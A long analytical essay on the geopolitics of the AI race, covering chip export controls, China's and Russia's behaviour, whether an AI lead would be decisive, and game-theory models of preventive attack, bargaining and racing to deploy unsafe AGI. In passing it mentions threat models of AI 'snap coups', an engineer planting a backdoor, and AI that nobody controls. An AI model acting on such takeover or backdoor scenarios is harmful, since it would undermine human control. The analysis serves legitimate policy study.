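Finally, some officials may sincerely believe in a different kind of victory, in which other countries depend on American technology. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the senators that America "must win the global AI competition" and that it is best served when the world's AI infrastructure "is built on American technology". If this is what winning means, a Chinese company that depends on Nvidia is part of the victory. Kessler defended the H200 sales similarly, saying they would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem", and the White House had said in its plan that whoever had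 the largest ecosystem would set the world's standards.

Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs a financial services company, compared Huang's approach to that of a drug dealer, who gains power over customers by getting them hooked. Dario Amodei had already responded to this argument in January 2026. He thinks China will build its own chip industry whatever America does, so the sales merely help it through the years when its own chips are worse. Beijing's behaviour supports Amodei on this point, since a government that restricts imports of the chips is unlikely to let itself become dependent on them.

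The belief in an American ecosystem also doesn't explain the rule on rented chips. A Chinese company that rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia is building on American technology, which is a success by Huang's principle, yet the new rule restricts it. Divided government therefore seems to explain the changes of direction best, with commercial pressure helping one side and the belief in selling to the world giving that side a respectable argument. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be lying, or anyone with the power to decide to believe that the winner takes all. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who supports tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, told senators that America's lead "is not irreversible, it has to be sustained".

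### Is China racing to AGI?

Around 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several of the largest Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia then stopped shipping the chips without explaining why.

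This is probably the best single piece of evidence about what Beijing believes. A government that expected the first AGI to settle everything in two or three years would take every good chip it could get, from anyone, and worry about dependence afterwards. China was short of computing power and refused most of what was on offer in order to help its own chipmakers. It seems to expect a long competition in which America could cut off supplies at any time. (Beijing might also have suspected hidden controls in the chips, or wanted to bargain for Blackwells.)

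Beijing's spending follows the same priorities. In May 2024 the central government set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) meant to last many years. That is about a twentieth of what Feng expects to go into data centres in one year. The comparison understates China's effort, because local governments, state banks and technology companies add a great deal more. But the central government put this money into making chips at home, not into a crash programme for AGI.

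China's treatment of AI researchers looks more like the behavior of a country in a race. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would give away secrets. This suggests that China considers AI strategic, but a government might do the same for any strategic industry, including one in which it expected to compete for decades.

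Feng doubts that China wants the most dangerous models, because a model that could turn on humanity is arguably not in Beijing's interest. VandeHei describes a Chinese government preoccupied with adoption and control, and more worried about AI turning against the regime than against humanity. China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that AI threatened "political security". One American official said that Chen's article accurately reflected private thinking inside Xi's government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026). This is a rival's account of what Chinese leaders think, so it deserves some caution, but the official had no obvious reason to exaggerate their fears.

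On the other hand, the *Los Angeles Times* describes both countries as driving "a headlong race". Some Chinese companies want AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive called it the company's primary objective. VandeHei writes that both governments agree that the country with the most powerful AI will win the coming decades economically and militarily. He adds that China's latest five-year plan mentions AI 52 times, five times as often as the previous one, and has a full chapter on computing power. Smugglers are still bringing Nvidia's chips into China, as Huang admitted to the Senate, which suggests that some buyers there want them badly.

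Much of this disagreement comes from using "China" to mean both the companies and the state. The companies behave much like American ones and buy whatever chips they can. The state has let them publish many of their best models for anyone to download, which it probably wouldn't do if it believed those models would decide who rules the world. This may change if China takes the lead, since a country that is behind gives up less by releasing its models. For now, the state appears to want a strong AI industry that nobody can shut down, and to tolerate companies that also want AGI.

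### The case that there is no race

Arbel and Tokson deny that there is a race on either side, mainly because knowledge about AI leaks. OpenAI kept quiet about how it built o1, its first "reasoning" model, but the model's release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked. DeepSeek had its own version, R1, four months later. Chinese companies have also trained their models on the answers of American ones. Anthropic says it traced more than 16 million such exchanges with its models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up also speeds up the follower. In their view, the only lasting way to win would be to disable China permanently, by conquest or the threat of annihilation, and they think officials who want this should say so openly.

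Some of the best evidence against Arbel and Tokson is in their own article. They concede that the makers of stealth aircraft and of the machines that print the finest chips have kept their leads for decades, because both technologies depend on factories and practical skill that nobody can download. They think AI is different, but AI runs on those chips. According to VandeHei, most experts estimate that China's best models are still about half a year behind, despite all the leaks. Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun using their most advanced models to train the next ones. Arbel and Tokson reply that self-improvement would give a durable lead only if progress became exponential, and they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to prevent that.

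Even if the winner-take-all prize is an illusion, competitors may still be racing for it. Whether there is a race depends on how they behave, and here the evidence is mixed. American companies are clearly racing one another. The US government encourages them, but it has also allowed China to buy some older AI chips, which Beijing has mostly declined to use.

### Russia

The gap between what leaders said about AI and what they did was widest in Russia. In 2019, when Putin said that whoever gained a monopoly in AI would rule the world, he and his ministers were discussing an investment of up to $1.4 billion over several years, which is less than Nvidia's sales to China in one quarter of 2026.

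Russia's computing power is smaller still. Its revised strategy of 2024 set a target of one exaflop by 2030, which takes between 1,000 and 15,000 H200s, depending on how precisely the machines calculate. Meeting that target would have used at most 2.5% of the chips waiting in Hong Kong.

Sanctions and a smaller economy partly explain Russia's lack of computing power, and neither Nvidia's lobbying nor a divided cabinet can explain the rest. But Russia has still managed to spend well over $100 billion a year on its armed forces during the war in Ukraine. If Putin had believed his 2017 claim that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, Russia would probably have put some of its military budget into computing long before the war made chips hard to buy.

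By November 2026 his statements were more in line with his budgets. The state outlet Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports him saying that the most advanced models were becoming ever more expensive, that their commercial success was "most likely not guaranteed", and that the banks lending to such projects were taking a risk. He would not worry about the banks' loans if he expected the winner in AI to rule the world.

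## How much would the winner really win?

Governments mostly don't act as if the winner of the AI race would take everything, but they could be mistaken. The dominance doctrine, which Amadori and colleagues set out largely in its supporters' own words, is the argument that the winner would. It has four steps. First, AI systems take over AI research, which speeds up progress. Second, a small lead grows into a large one. Third, the leader turns its better AI into military or economic superiority. Fourth, it uses that superiority to stop its rivals from recovering. If any step fails, coming first may still be worth a great deal, but the losers keep much more than the doctrine implies.

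### Does a small lead grow?

The AI companies' own figures suggest the first step has begun. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", though Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. Results were less encouraging in an outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

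Faster research doesn't necessarily widen a lead. Suppose the leader is a year ahead and AI doubles in capability every six months on both sides. The leader is four times as capable as the follower. If the doubling time never changes, the leader will still be four times as capable in ten years, and the follower will still reach each level one year later. To pull further ahead in relative terms, the leader needs the doubling time to keep shrinking, for example from six months to three months and then to six weeks.

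When Amadori and colleagues write that the gap could only grow once AI does the research, they assume that progress keeps accelerating. They expect AI to help with chip shortages too, by designing better chips. That may be right, but someone would still have to build the factories to make those chips.

There was little sign of continuous acceleration by late 2026. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one index. The best score on it rose by about 6 points a year before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and has risen in a straight line since, by 14 points a year. This looks like one change of pace rather than an explosion. (A straight line on a constructed index could still hide faster growth in something that matters more, and Anthropic's 26% is too recent to have had much effect on the trend.)

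Epoch AI has also measured how far behind the followers are. It usually compares open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. Many of the best open models are Chinese, so the comparison also roughly indicates the gap between China and the United States. The table draws on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings with dates, and on its direct comparison of the two countries.

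| Who is behind whom | At what | When Epoch AI reported it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open models behind closed ones | General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Open models behind closed ones | General ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open models behind closed ones | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open models behind closed ones | Cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
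| Chinese models behind American ones | General ability | Covers the period since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

These figures don't show the lead growing rapidly or disappearing, and the change from three months to four is too small to call a trend. The longer lag in cyber capabilities is more interesting because those capabilities matter more to an army than general test scores do.

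Epoch AI equates the four-month lag with 8 points on its index, or about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the frontier's recent pace, gaining 8 points takes closer to seven months, so the lag depends partly on how one measures it. A country with GPT-5.5 could hardly have imposed its will on one with GPT-5. People who believe a lead could be decisive are mostly thinking of later models, which they expect to differ much more from one another.

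Other measurements make the gap look smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index found the difference between the best American and Chinese models had largely closed. This needn't contradict Epoch AI, because a model that is seven months behind can look almost equal on a test where the best models all score close to the maximum.

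On the other hand, copying is often less complete than it first appears. DeepSeek's R1 quickly followed OpenAI's o1, but no open model had caught up with o1 even after 11 months on the tests in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing*. The gap is smaller on Epoch AI's index, where DeepSeek's updated model of May 2025 is within a point of o1.

Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". So far, followers have stayed within months of the leaders. The later cycles have barely started, though, so the prediction hasn't failed yet.

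Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to expect followers to keep up. Each further improvement may take the leader more resources than the last, while a follower can train its models on the output of the leader's models or steal the models themselves. Security specialists generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means a company could withstand the most determined attack by a well-resourced state. A company that kept its best models to itself would be harder to imitate, but a foreign intelligence service could still steal them until the company improved its security.

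### What would better AI buy?

Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect advanced AI to produce new weapons faster than rivals can prepare for them. Amadori and colleagues' examples include drone swarms, engineered diseases, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and missile defences that stop anything it still manages to launch. One supporter they quote, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, suggests that a country with superintelligence might overwhelm the rest as the conquistadors did the Aztecs. That conquest was less one-sided than the comparison implies, because Hernán Cortés had many thousands of indigenous allies and smallpox killed a large part of the population he was fighting.

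The Industrial Revolution is better evidence that a technological lead can be worth an enormous amount, and can even decide who rules whom. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) notes that in 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62%, China 6% and India less than 2%. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80% of the world's land.

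But this took more than a century, and the winner, "Europe", was several competing countries. Britain industrialised first, but within a few generations it had strong industrial rivals on the same continent, and in 1914 these powers went to war with one another. Countries that caught up a few decades late did rather well, while those that never caught up in that period suffered terribly. If AI follows the same pattern, avoiding being left out would matter much more than coming first.

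A modern leader would also face nuclear weapons, which the Aztecs and the Qing dynasty did not have. China has about 600 warheads. An attack that destroyed 99% of them would leave six, which could kill millions of people. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks that superintelligence could overcome even a nuclear arsenal, because robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. That might work eventually, but it requires a great deal of hardware as well as clever software, and the rival would see some of the hardware being built. Even without equally good AI, the rival could respond with more missiles, better hiding places or sabotage long before the defences were finished.

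Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also suggest that a state may need a very large lead in AI to dominate others. If levels of AI capability were numbered, dominance might take something like level 30 against level 15, though people often talk as if the first to reach some level could dominate everyone one level below. Very advanced AI could then give a state power over a country with today's systems, but not over one that was slightly behind.

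AI might also spread destructive power instead of concentrating it. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers both that AGI could change the nuclear balance and that it could mainly put dangerous abilities in more hands. There is some evidence for the second possibility. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, could build working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each from security fixes that its developers had published but not yet sent to users. Attackers can evidently still do a lot of harm with a model half a year behind the frontier.

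Even if one country gained a decisive advantage, its citizens might not be the winners. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the AI takes over the government. That could be a few officials, or an engineer who has planted a backdoor. Winning would also be worth much less if nobody controlled the AI.

### The inventor and the user

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the country that invents a technology is often not the one that gains the most power from it. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he looks at past industrial revolutions and thinks that the diffusion of general technologies, such as machine tools, electricity or computing, mattered more to a country's rise than dominating a new industry and keeping the profits, which is the usual explanation. Diffusion takes decades because factories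 have to be redesigned and people have to learn new skills. The country that does it best tends to have many ordinary engineers, but not necessarily the most brilliant inventors.

The clearest case is the second industrial revolution, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The United States overtook Britain as the leading economy, although on the usual account it should have been Germany, which had the best chemists and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. American firms had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another, and American colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. Ding interprets Japan in the 1980s similarly. Japan did extremely well in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States used computers more widely and stayed ahead.

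Ding's argument suggests that the winner doesn't have to be the country with the best laboratory, and that a seven-month lead would matter little in a process that lasts thirty years. Jake Sullivan and, eventually, Vladimir Putin have said similar things about adoption. The prize could still be large, since America's rise changed the twentieth century.

Ding's evidence is limited because he has only a few industrial revolutions to work with, and countries differ in many ways at once. America, for example, also had far more land and people than Britain. More importantly, AI might remove the obstacle that slowed down the earlier technologies. Factories needed trained electricians to use electric motors, but AI agents may be able to rewrite a company's software and teach its staff, in which case diffusion could take years instead of decades. It would probably still be slow where it depends on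 physical construction.

Ding and Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, have also applied the argument to armies. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise it, they think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance, because military strength depends mainly on how many of the most important weapons, such as drones, a country has. That favours countries with many factories, especially China, which has the most.

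Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, reached a similar conclusion about armies with a different argument in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. In his theory, how a new way of fighting changes the balance of power depends on how much it costs to adopt and how much an army has to reorganise. The first to adopt an expensive and disruptive innovation keeps an edge because it spreads slowly, but that edge disappears when the innovation is cheap and based on commercial technology, because others adopt it quickly.

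Militaries have lost out to rivals that had the same technology but used it better. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but used the planes mainly to spot targets for its battleships, which its admirals had built their careers on. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realised that the planes could do the attacking. In 1940 France and Britain had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, as Germany did, but the Germans had worked out how to combine them.

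Horowitz described two possible futures for AI. If armies could adapt civilian AI, many countries would get it and no lead would last long. If the most useful military systems had no civilian equivalent, or needed more computing power than most countries could afford, the United States, China and perhaps Russia would move far ahead of everyone else. Events since 2018 have had elements of both. Only a few companies can afford to train the best models, as in his second future, but some of them then let anyone download those models.

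Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, which does one kind of task, so his article is weaker evidence about AGI, to which he gave only a paragraph. He wrote that AGI could end the competition if the first country to build it could lock in its lead before others caught up, but he thought this unlikely. A supporter of the dominance doctrine would reply that his theory is about how human organisations adapt, and that superintelligence might do the adapting for them.

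### Four years with the only bomb

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 is the nearest thing to a test of how much a country gains from being the only one with a revolutionary technology.

The American nuclear monopoly was certainly worth something. The bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki helped to end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. The monopoly made it easier for the United States to cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million by 1947 while still underwriting the security of Western Europe. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, Washington sent bombers to Britain of the type used against Hiroshima. The Soviets did not shoot down the planes supplying the city, and they lifted the blockade in May 1949. The bomb may have restrained Stalin, although he may not have wanted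 another war anyway.

The list of what the American nuclear monopoly failed to achieve is longer. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with, and came home without an agreement. Stalin tightened his hold on Eastern Europe and rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in 1948 and were winning the civil war in China by the time the monopoly ended. Soviet scientists, with help from spies inside the American project, tested their own bomb after four years, even though American secrecy had been much stricter than that of any AI company today.

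Part of the explanation is that America had very few atomic bombs, about nine in 1946 and 50 in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with such bombs. The committee estimated that the attack would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity but would not by itself make the country surrender.

More bombs did not solve the problem, however. By 1950 the United States had about 300 and the Soviet Union about five, but America's three-year war against China and North Korea still ended in a draw. Argentina, which had no nuclear weapons, invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 even though Britain had them. In limited wars like these, the weaker side knows that nuclear weapons are too terrible for its opponent to use over such stakes.

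These cases are strong evidence that sole possession of the most powerful technology does not automatically bring control over other countries, but weaker evidence about a government willing to do anything. Harry Truman never tried to conquer the Soviet Union, so nobody knows what a more ruthless president could have extorted from it. AI is also more flexible than a bomb. A state could use it every day to spy, persuade, design weapons or disable a power station without killing anyone, and a threat to do these things would be much easier to believe than a threat to destroy Moscow.

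### Is the prize worth racing for?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing to AGI is not in any country's interest, even that of the likely winner. They give three main reasons: racing makes several separate catastrophes more likely, because countries in a hurry neglect safety; a decisive advantage is harder to get than supporters of racing think; and there are alternatives, mainly international cooperation and perhaps deterrence.

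Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum change the payoffs they attribute to supporters of racing. If both sides race, each gets 1 instead of 2, because of the added danger. A country that races alone gets 3 instead of 4, because it may not gain a decisive advantage. The other payoffs stay the same. With these changes, they say, racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

That is true only in a strict sense. If the rival holds back, a country gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So racing never does worse and sometimes does better. On these numbers, a country should hold back only if doing so makes its rival much less likely to race. The probability has to fall by more than a third, for example from 90% to below 60%. (The authors stress that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the exact threshold means little. They also note that human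 extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory, which would strengthen their case.)

Their weakest premise is therefore that each side's restraint strongly affects the other. They give reasons for it, including evidence that China was not racing for AGI when they wrote, but they decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. An American official convinced that China will race whatever the United States does could accept nearly everything else in the paper and still support racing.

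Amadori and colleagues classify opinions about AI mainly by two premises: that AI will become powerful enough to overturn the existing order, and that people will be able to control it. The dominance doctrine needs both premises. Supporters of the replacement doctrine deny the first, and supporters of the extinction doctrine deny the second. The researchers do not try to settle how much the winner would gain.

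The weakest part of this scheme is the assumption that people who expect no single winner must also expect less from AI. Two countries could both build superintelligence within a few months of each other and then deter each other, as the Soviet Union and the United States did with hydrogen bombs. The scheme has no doctrine for someone who expects that outcome. The paper was written by staff at ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture. It also acknowledges that many experts fit more than one doctrine, and it cites Dario Amodei in its evidence for all three.

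### Acting on a guess

Small disagreements about the four steps lead to large disagreements about the chance of a decisive advantage. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, should put the overall chance at about 6%, while someone who gives each step 80% should put it at about 41%. Both sets of guesses seem defensible on the evidence of 2026. A government couldn't decide what to do from either figure alone, because even a 6% chance of permanent foreign rule is alarming, and even at 41% the winner would be more likely than not to fall short of taking all.

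More evidence will arrive on the first two steps. If AI systems are taking over AI research, the line on Epoch AI's index should bend upwards and the followers should fall further behind. The other two steps can't be checked this way, because no test score can show whether a lead in AI would let one nuclear power disarm another. A president could get proof of that only by trying it or by watching a rival succeed, and he has to decide about chips, budgets and treaties before either happens.

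## How can a belief about the prize push a crisis towards attack?

A government that thinks its rival is close to a decisive lead in AI can wait or try to stop the rival by force. It has to base that choice on its own estimate of the prize. The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate how much the choice can depend on that estimate.

Suppose a state believes that its rival will gain a decisive lead with probability q, and that this would cost it an amount L. An attack on the rival's data centres would prevent the lead with probability s and would cost C in retaliation, casualties and lost trade. If the state waits, it expects to lose q × L. If it attacks, it pays C for certain and may still lose L, because the attack may fail, so it expects to lose C + (1 − s) × q × L. Attacking is the cheaper choice when

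s × q × L > C

Suppose q is 0.3, s is 0.5 and C is 10. A state that thinks L is 50 gets 7.5 on the left side, which is less than C, so it waits. A state that thinks L is 100 gets 15 and attacks. The switch from waiting to attacking comes when L is about 67. Two governments with the same bombs and the same view of the rival's chances can therefore make opposite choices if one takes talk of world domination more seriously.

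The condition uses the government's belief about L, the loss from losing the AI race, rather than the actual loss. A government that believes the loss would be 100 attacks even if the true loss is 20, and one that believes it would be 50 waits even if the true loss is 500. The other three quantities are beliefs too, but generals can learn something about C and s from exercises and past wars. They have much less evidence about L.

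The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose the state believes L is 100 and could find out within a year whether the rival's project is serious. The odds are even, and q is 0.6 if the project is serious and zero if it isn't. Attacking now gains 5 on average, while waiting and attacking only if the project turns out to be serious gains 10. But if the rival will use the year to harden its data centres, so that s falls to 0.3, waiting gains only 4 and the state does better to attack at once. A belief that the contest will be over soon can therefore be as dangerous as a belief that the prize is enormous, because it removes the reason to wait for better information.

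### Fearing what the other side believes

So far the state has only worried about losing the race. Now suppose that the rival may strike first with probability r and do damage D, and that attacking forestalls this. The condition becomes

s × q × L + r × D > C

The first part is the motive for a preventive attack, and the second is the motive for a pre-emptive one. If a state thinks the stakes are modest, with L at 50, and D is 20, the first part is still 7.5, so the second must be more than 2.5. Any r above 0.125, or one chance in eight, is enough.

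A winner-take-all belief can cause even a government that doesn't hold it to attack. A government that regards the idea as science fiction will still attack if it thinks there is one chance in seven that the rival's leaders are convinced of it and will strike first. If attacking forestalls the rival's strike only half the time, that chance, r, has to exceed one in four. If the rival could hit back just as hard afterwards, the second motive, forestalling its strike, disappears.

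The rival can make the same calculation, so its fear may grow in response. In his 1958 essay on surprise attack, Thomas Schelling examined whether a small chance of attack could multiply in this way. The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2012), in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, use a game that lets readers follow the process step by step. Two leaders simultaneously choose between a hawkish action, such as arming or attacking, and a dovish one. Each knows how much a hawkish action would harm him, but not how much it would harm the other.

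| | The other side is hawkish | The other side is dovish |
|---|---|---|
| I am hawkish | Minus my cost | The gain from exploiting the other, minus my cost |
| I am dovish | Minus the damage from holding back | 0 |

Suppose that the gain from exploiting a dove is 2, the damage from holding back against a hawk is 4, and leaders' costs of acting hawkishly are spread evenly between 0 and 6. (These numbers are invented, but they satisfy the assumptions of the game.) A third of leaders have costs below 2 and choose the hawkish action whatever they expect the other leader to do. Some leaders with slightly higher costs know this and become hawkish out of fear, which raises the share to 44%. That increase leads a few more to join them, raising it to 48%. The share eventually settles at half, so one leader in six is hawkish only because of what he thinks the other might do.

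Suppose both leaders come to believe the prize is bigger, so that the gain from exploiting the other rises from 2 to 3 and the damage from holding back rises from 4 to 5. The share of leaders who are hawkish whatever they expect the other to do then rises from a third to a half, and the share who end up hawkish rises from a half to three quarters. The chance that both sides choose peace falls from one in four to one in sixteen.

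The spiral occurs only if a leader loses more by holding back against a hawk than he gains by exploiting a dove. Economists then call the two sides' actions strategic complements, because aggression by one makes aggression more attractive to the other. If the gain is larger, a leader who expects aggression prefers to hold back, like a driver who swerves because he expects an oncoming car to keep going. The spiral also requires enough uncertainty about the other side's costs, because a leader who knew that he faced a dove would have no reason to be afraid.

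Real leaders may systematically misjudge the other side. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in the 1970s that governments tend to assume a rival can see their peaceful intentions, so they read its defensive reactions as evidence of hostility. An American official who regards chip restrictions as purely defensive may take China's response as proof that it wants to dominate. In the model, this official's estimate of r is too high, and his Chinese counterpart probably makes the same mistake.

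### Why the two sides may fail to make a deal

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting, because war destroys things they could have divided. In his example, two states are dividing $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If each has an even chance of winning the $100, each expects to gain $30 from a war, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30.

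But Fearon points out that if both sides are sure of winning, each expects $80 from a war, so no division of the $100 can satisfy both. States could in principle correct this mistake by comparing what they know. They often don't, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or to hide it so that the other can't prepare.

AI may make such disagreements worse. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. A state could also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer systems. Both sides might then expect to win.

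More information would help with that problem, but it cannot make a promise binding. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that war can happen even when each side knows everything about the other. A settlement that both prefer to war still exists, but nobody can make them keep it. He finds that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power, can make a settlement fail in preventive war, in pre-emptive attack and in disputes over anything that makes its owner stronger later.

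AI could produce all three. For example, a concession on advanced chips this year would strengthen the rival's bargaining position next year. Powell describes a separate route to war, in which a state decides that deterring its rival for ever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. A government that expected to spend a few per cent of its output every year just to keep up in AI might reach that conclusion.

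In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when states know little about each other's progress and may miscalculate. She thinks a faster, more transparent race could be safer. This seems right if both sides are overestimating each other. But transparency could also confirm that the rival is months from a decisive lead and intends to use it. By Powell's logic, that would make war more likely.

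### When talk calms and when it inflames

Fearon's model suggests that leaders may not be able to reduce this danger through talk alone. In the model, one state decides how much to take from another without knowing whether the other will fight. The threatened state first announces which interests it would defend. If the announcement itself carries no penalty, the threatened state will say whatever will make the other state take the least, whether or not it means to fight. The other state knows this and ignores the announcement, so the risk of war stays the same. German officials reasoned this way in July 1914, when they dismissed Russia's warnings as "blustering".

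By this logic, an American promise not to use superintelligence against China would be worthless to Beijing, and a Chinese warning that it would fight to prevent an American lead would also be worthless.

Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, reaches a different conclusion by giving the threatened state more choices than fighting or backing down. For example, it can also mobilise troops or adopt policies that drain its adversary's resources. Even a purely verbal threat is then risky to make because it provokes preparations, and this gives the listener some reason to believe it. In his simulations, such diplomatic statements make conflict less likely. He also finds that a determined state may keep its intentions to itself even though revealing them would have avoided a war.

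This fits AI better than Fearon's model does, because a Chinese government that takes talk of American dominance seriously can respond by building its own chip industry. Such talk therefore has a disadvantage for the American leaders who use it, whether or not they realise it.

Baliga and Sjöström found in 2004 that, in the game with the hawks and doves, the two leaders can help keep the peace simply by talking to each other when the two sides' actions are strategic complements. Moderates on both sides exchange peaceful messages and then act on them, including some whom fear would otherwise have made hawkish. In Kellogg Insight's *A Strategy for Peace*, an account of the research for general readers, one of the researchers says that "enough communication can occur to get out of it".

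Their 2012 paper adds a third party, the extremist, whose preferences are known to everyone and who can only make a public statement. If he is a hawk and the two sides' actions are strategic complements, his statement makes both leaders more aggressive. He provokes only when his own leader is a moderate who could go either way. The foreign leader hears the provocation and expects aggression, the moderate expects the foreign leader to react, and both choose the hawkish action. The extremist's silence also does harm, because the foreign leader infers from it that he isn't facing one of these moderates. Leaders on both sides would be better off without the extremist, even those who share his views.

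| Study | Who speaks? | Main assumption | What does cheap talk do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fearon | The threatened state | Words change neither side's payoffs | Nothing |
| Trager | An adversary | The threatened state can do more than fight or yield | Reveals intentions and makes conflict less likely |
| Baliga and Sjöström, 2004 | Both leaders | Each side's aggression encourages the other's | Helps moderates to keep the peace |
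| Baliga and Sjöström, 2012 | A known hawk | The same, and he knows his own leader's true preferences | Makes both leaders more aggressive |
| Baliga and Sjöström, 2012 | A known pacifist | Each side's aggression deters the other's | Makes his own leader back down and the other more aggressive |

An adviser or company head who calls for America to win the AI war looks a little like the hawkish extremist, because he has access to the president and foreign governments know his views. But the extremist's statement has an effect only because he doesn't always make it. Someone who issues the same warning every week tells Beijing very little about the president's mood. The model therefore describes a sudden alarm during a crisis better than it describes years of slogans.

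The prospects for direct talks also depend on what leaders mainly fear or hope for. When JD Vance asked whether an American pause might leave Americans "enslaved", he was worried about holding back while China went ahead. Talks have a chance of working if most leaders on both sides fear holding back while their rival goes ahead, but less of one if each side mainly hopes to press on while the other gives way.

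### The "suicide region"

Winner-take-all beliefs can also lead to disaster without an attack. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses "preemption" to mean deploying first rather than striking first, and argues that two states could rationally rush to deploy AGI that both consider unsafe.

In his model, AGI is worth V to the state that deploys it and costs I to deploy. It is safe with probability π, in which case the leader takes everything and the follower gets nothing. If it isn't safe, both are ruined and each loses D. The leader's expected payoff is πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the follower's is −(1 − π)D. The expected loss from ruin is the same for both, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is.

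Let I be 1, π be 0.5 and D be 10. If V, the value of AGI, is 5, the leader can expect to lose 3.5 and the follower 5. Both would be better off if nobody deployed AGI, but each would rather lead than follow. With the same I, π and D, states race once V exceeds 2, although deploying has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 12. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". A bigger possible disaster widens this region: if D rises to 100, states still race once V exceeds 2, but the break-even point rises to 102.

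Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that waits can expect to survive, so fear of retaliation discourages a first strike. A short version of the argument for policymakers, published by the Australian think tank the Lowy Institute, describes mutual destruction as no longer a deterrent but "merely a baseline condition".

The danger is greater still if a state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose it gives itself a 50% chance of deploying safely and its rival 40%. With D at 5, it will race once V exceeds 1 instead of 2. With D at 10, it will race for any prize. A laboratory that is unusually frightened of AI and unusually confident in its own precautions would then be the most eager to deploy it first.

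All this depends heavily on the winner taking everything. Tan shows that sharing the prize can eliminate the region. With the first set of numbers, this happens once the follower is guaranteed about 45% of the value of a safe AGI. But both states would have to believe that the winner would hand over the other's share, which brings back the commitment problem.

A more basic objection is that the harm from ruin cancels out only if the rival will deploy anyway. If one state's restraint makes the other wait, both gain time for safety research and ruin becomes less likely. Tan says explicitly that he is modelling a race already under way. He contrasts his result with that of Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who study the decision to start racing and find that cooperation can be stable when the harm from AI that nobody controls exceeds the advantage of being first.

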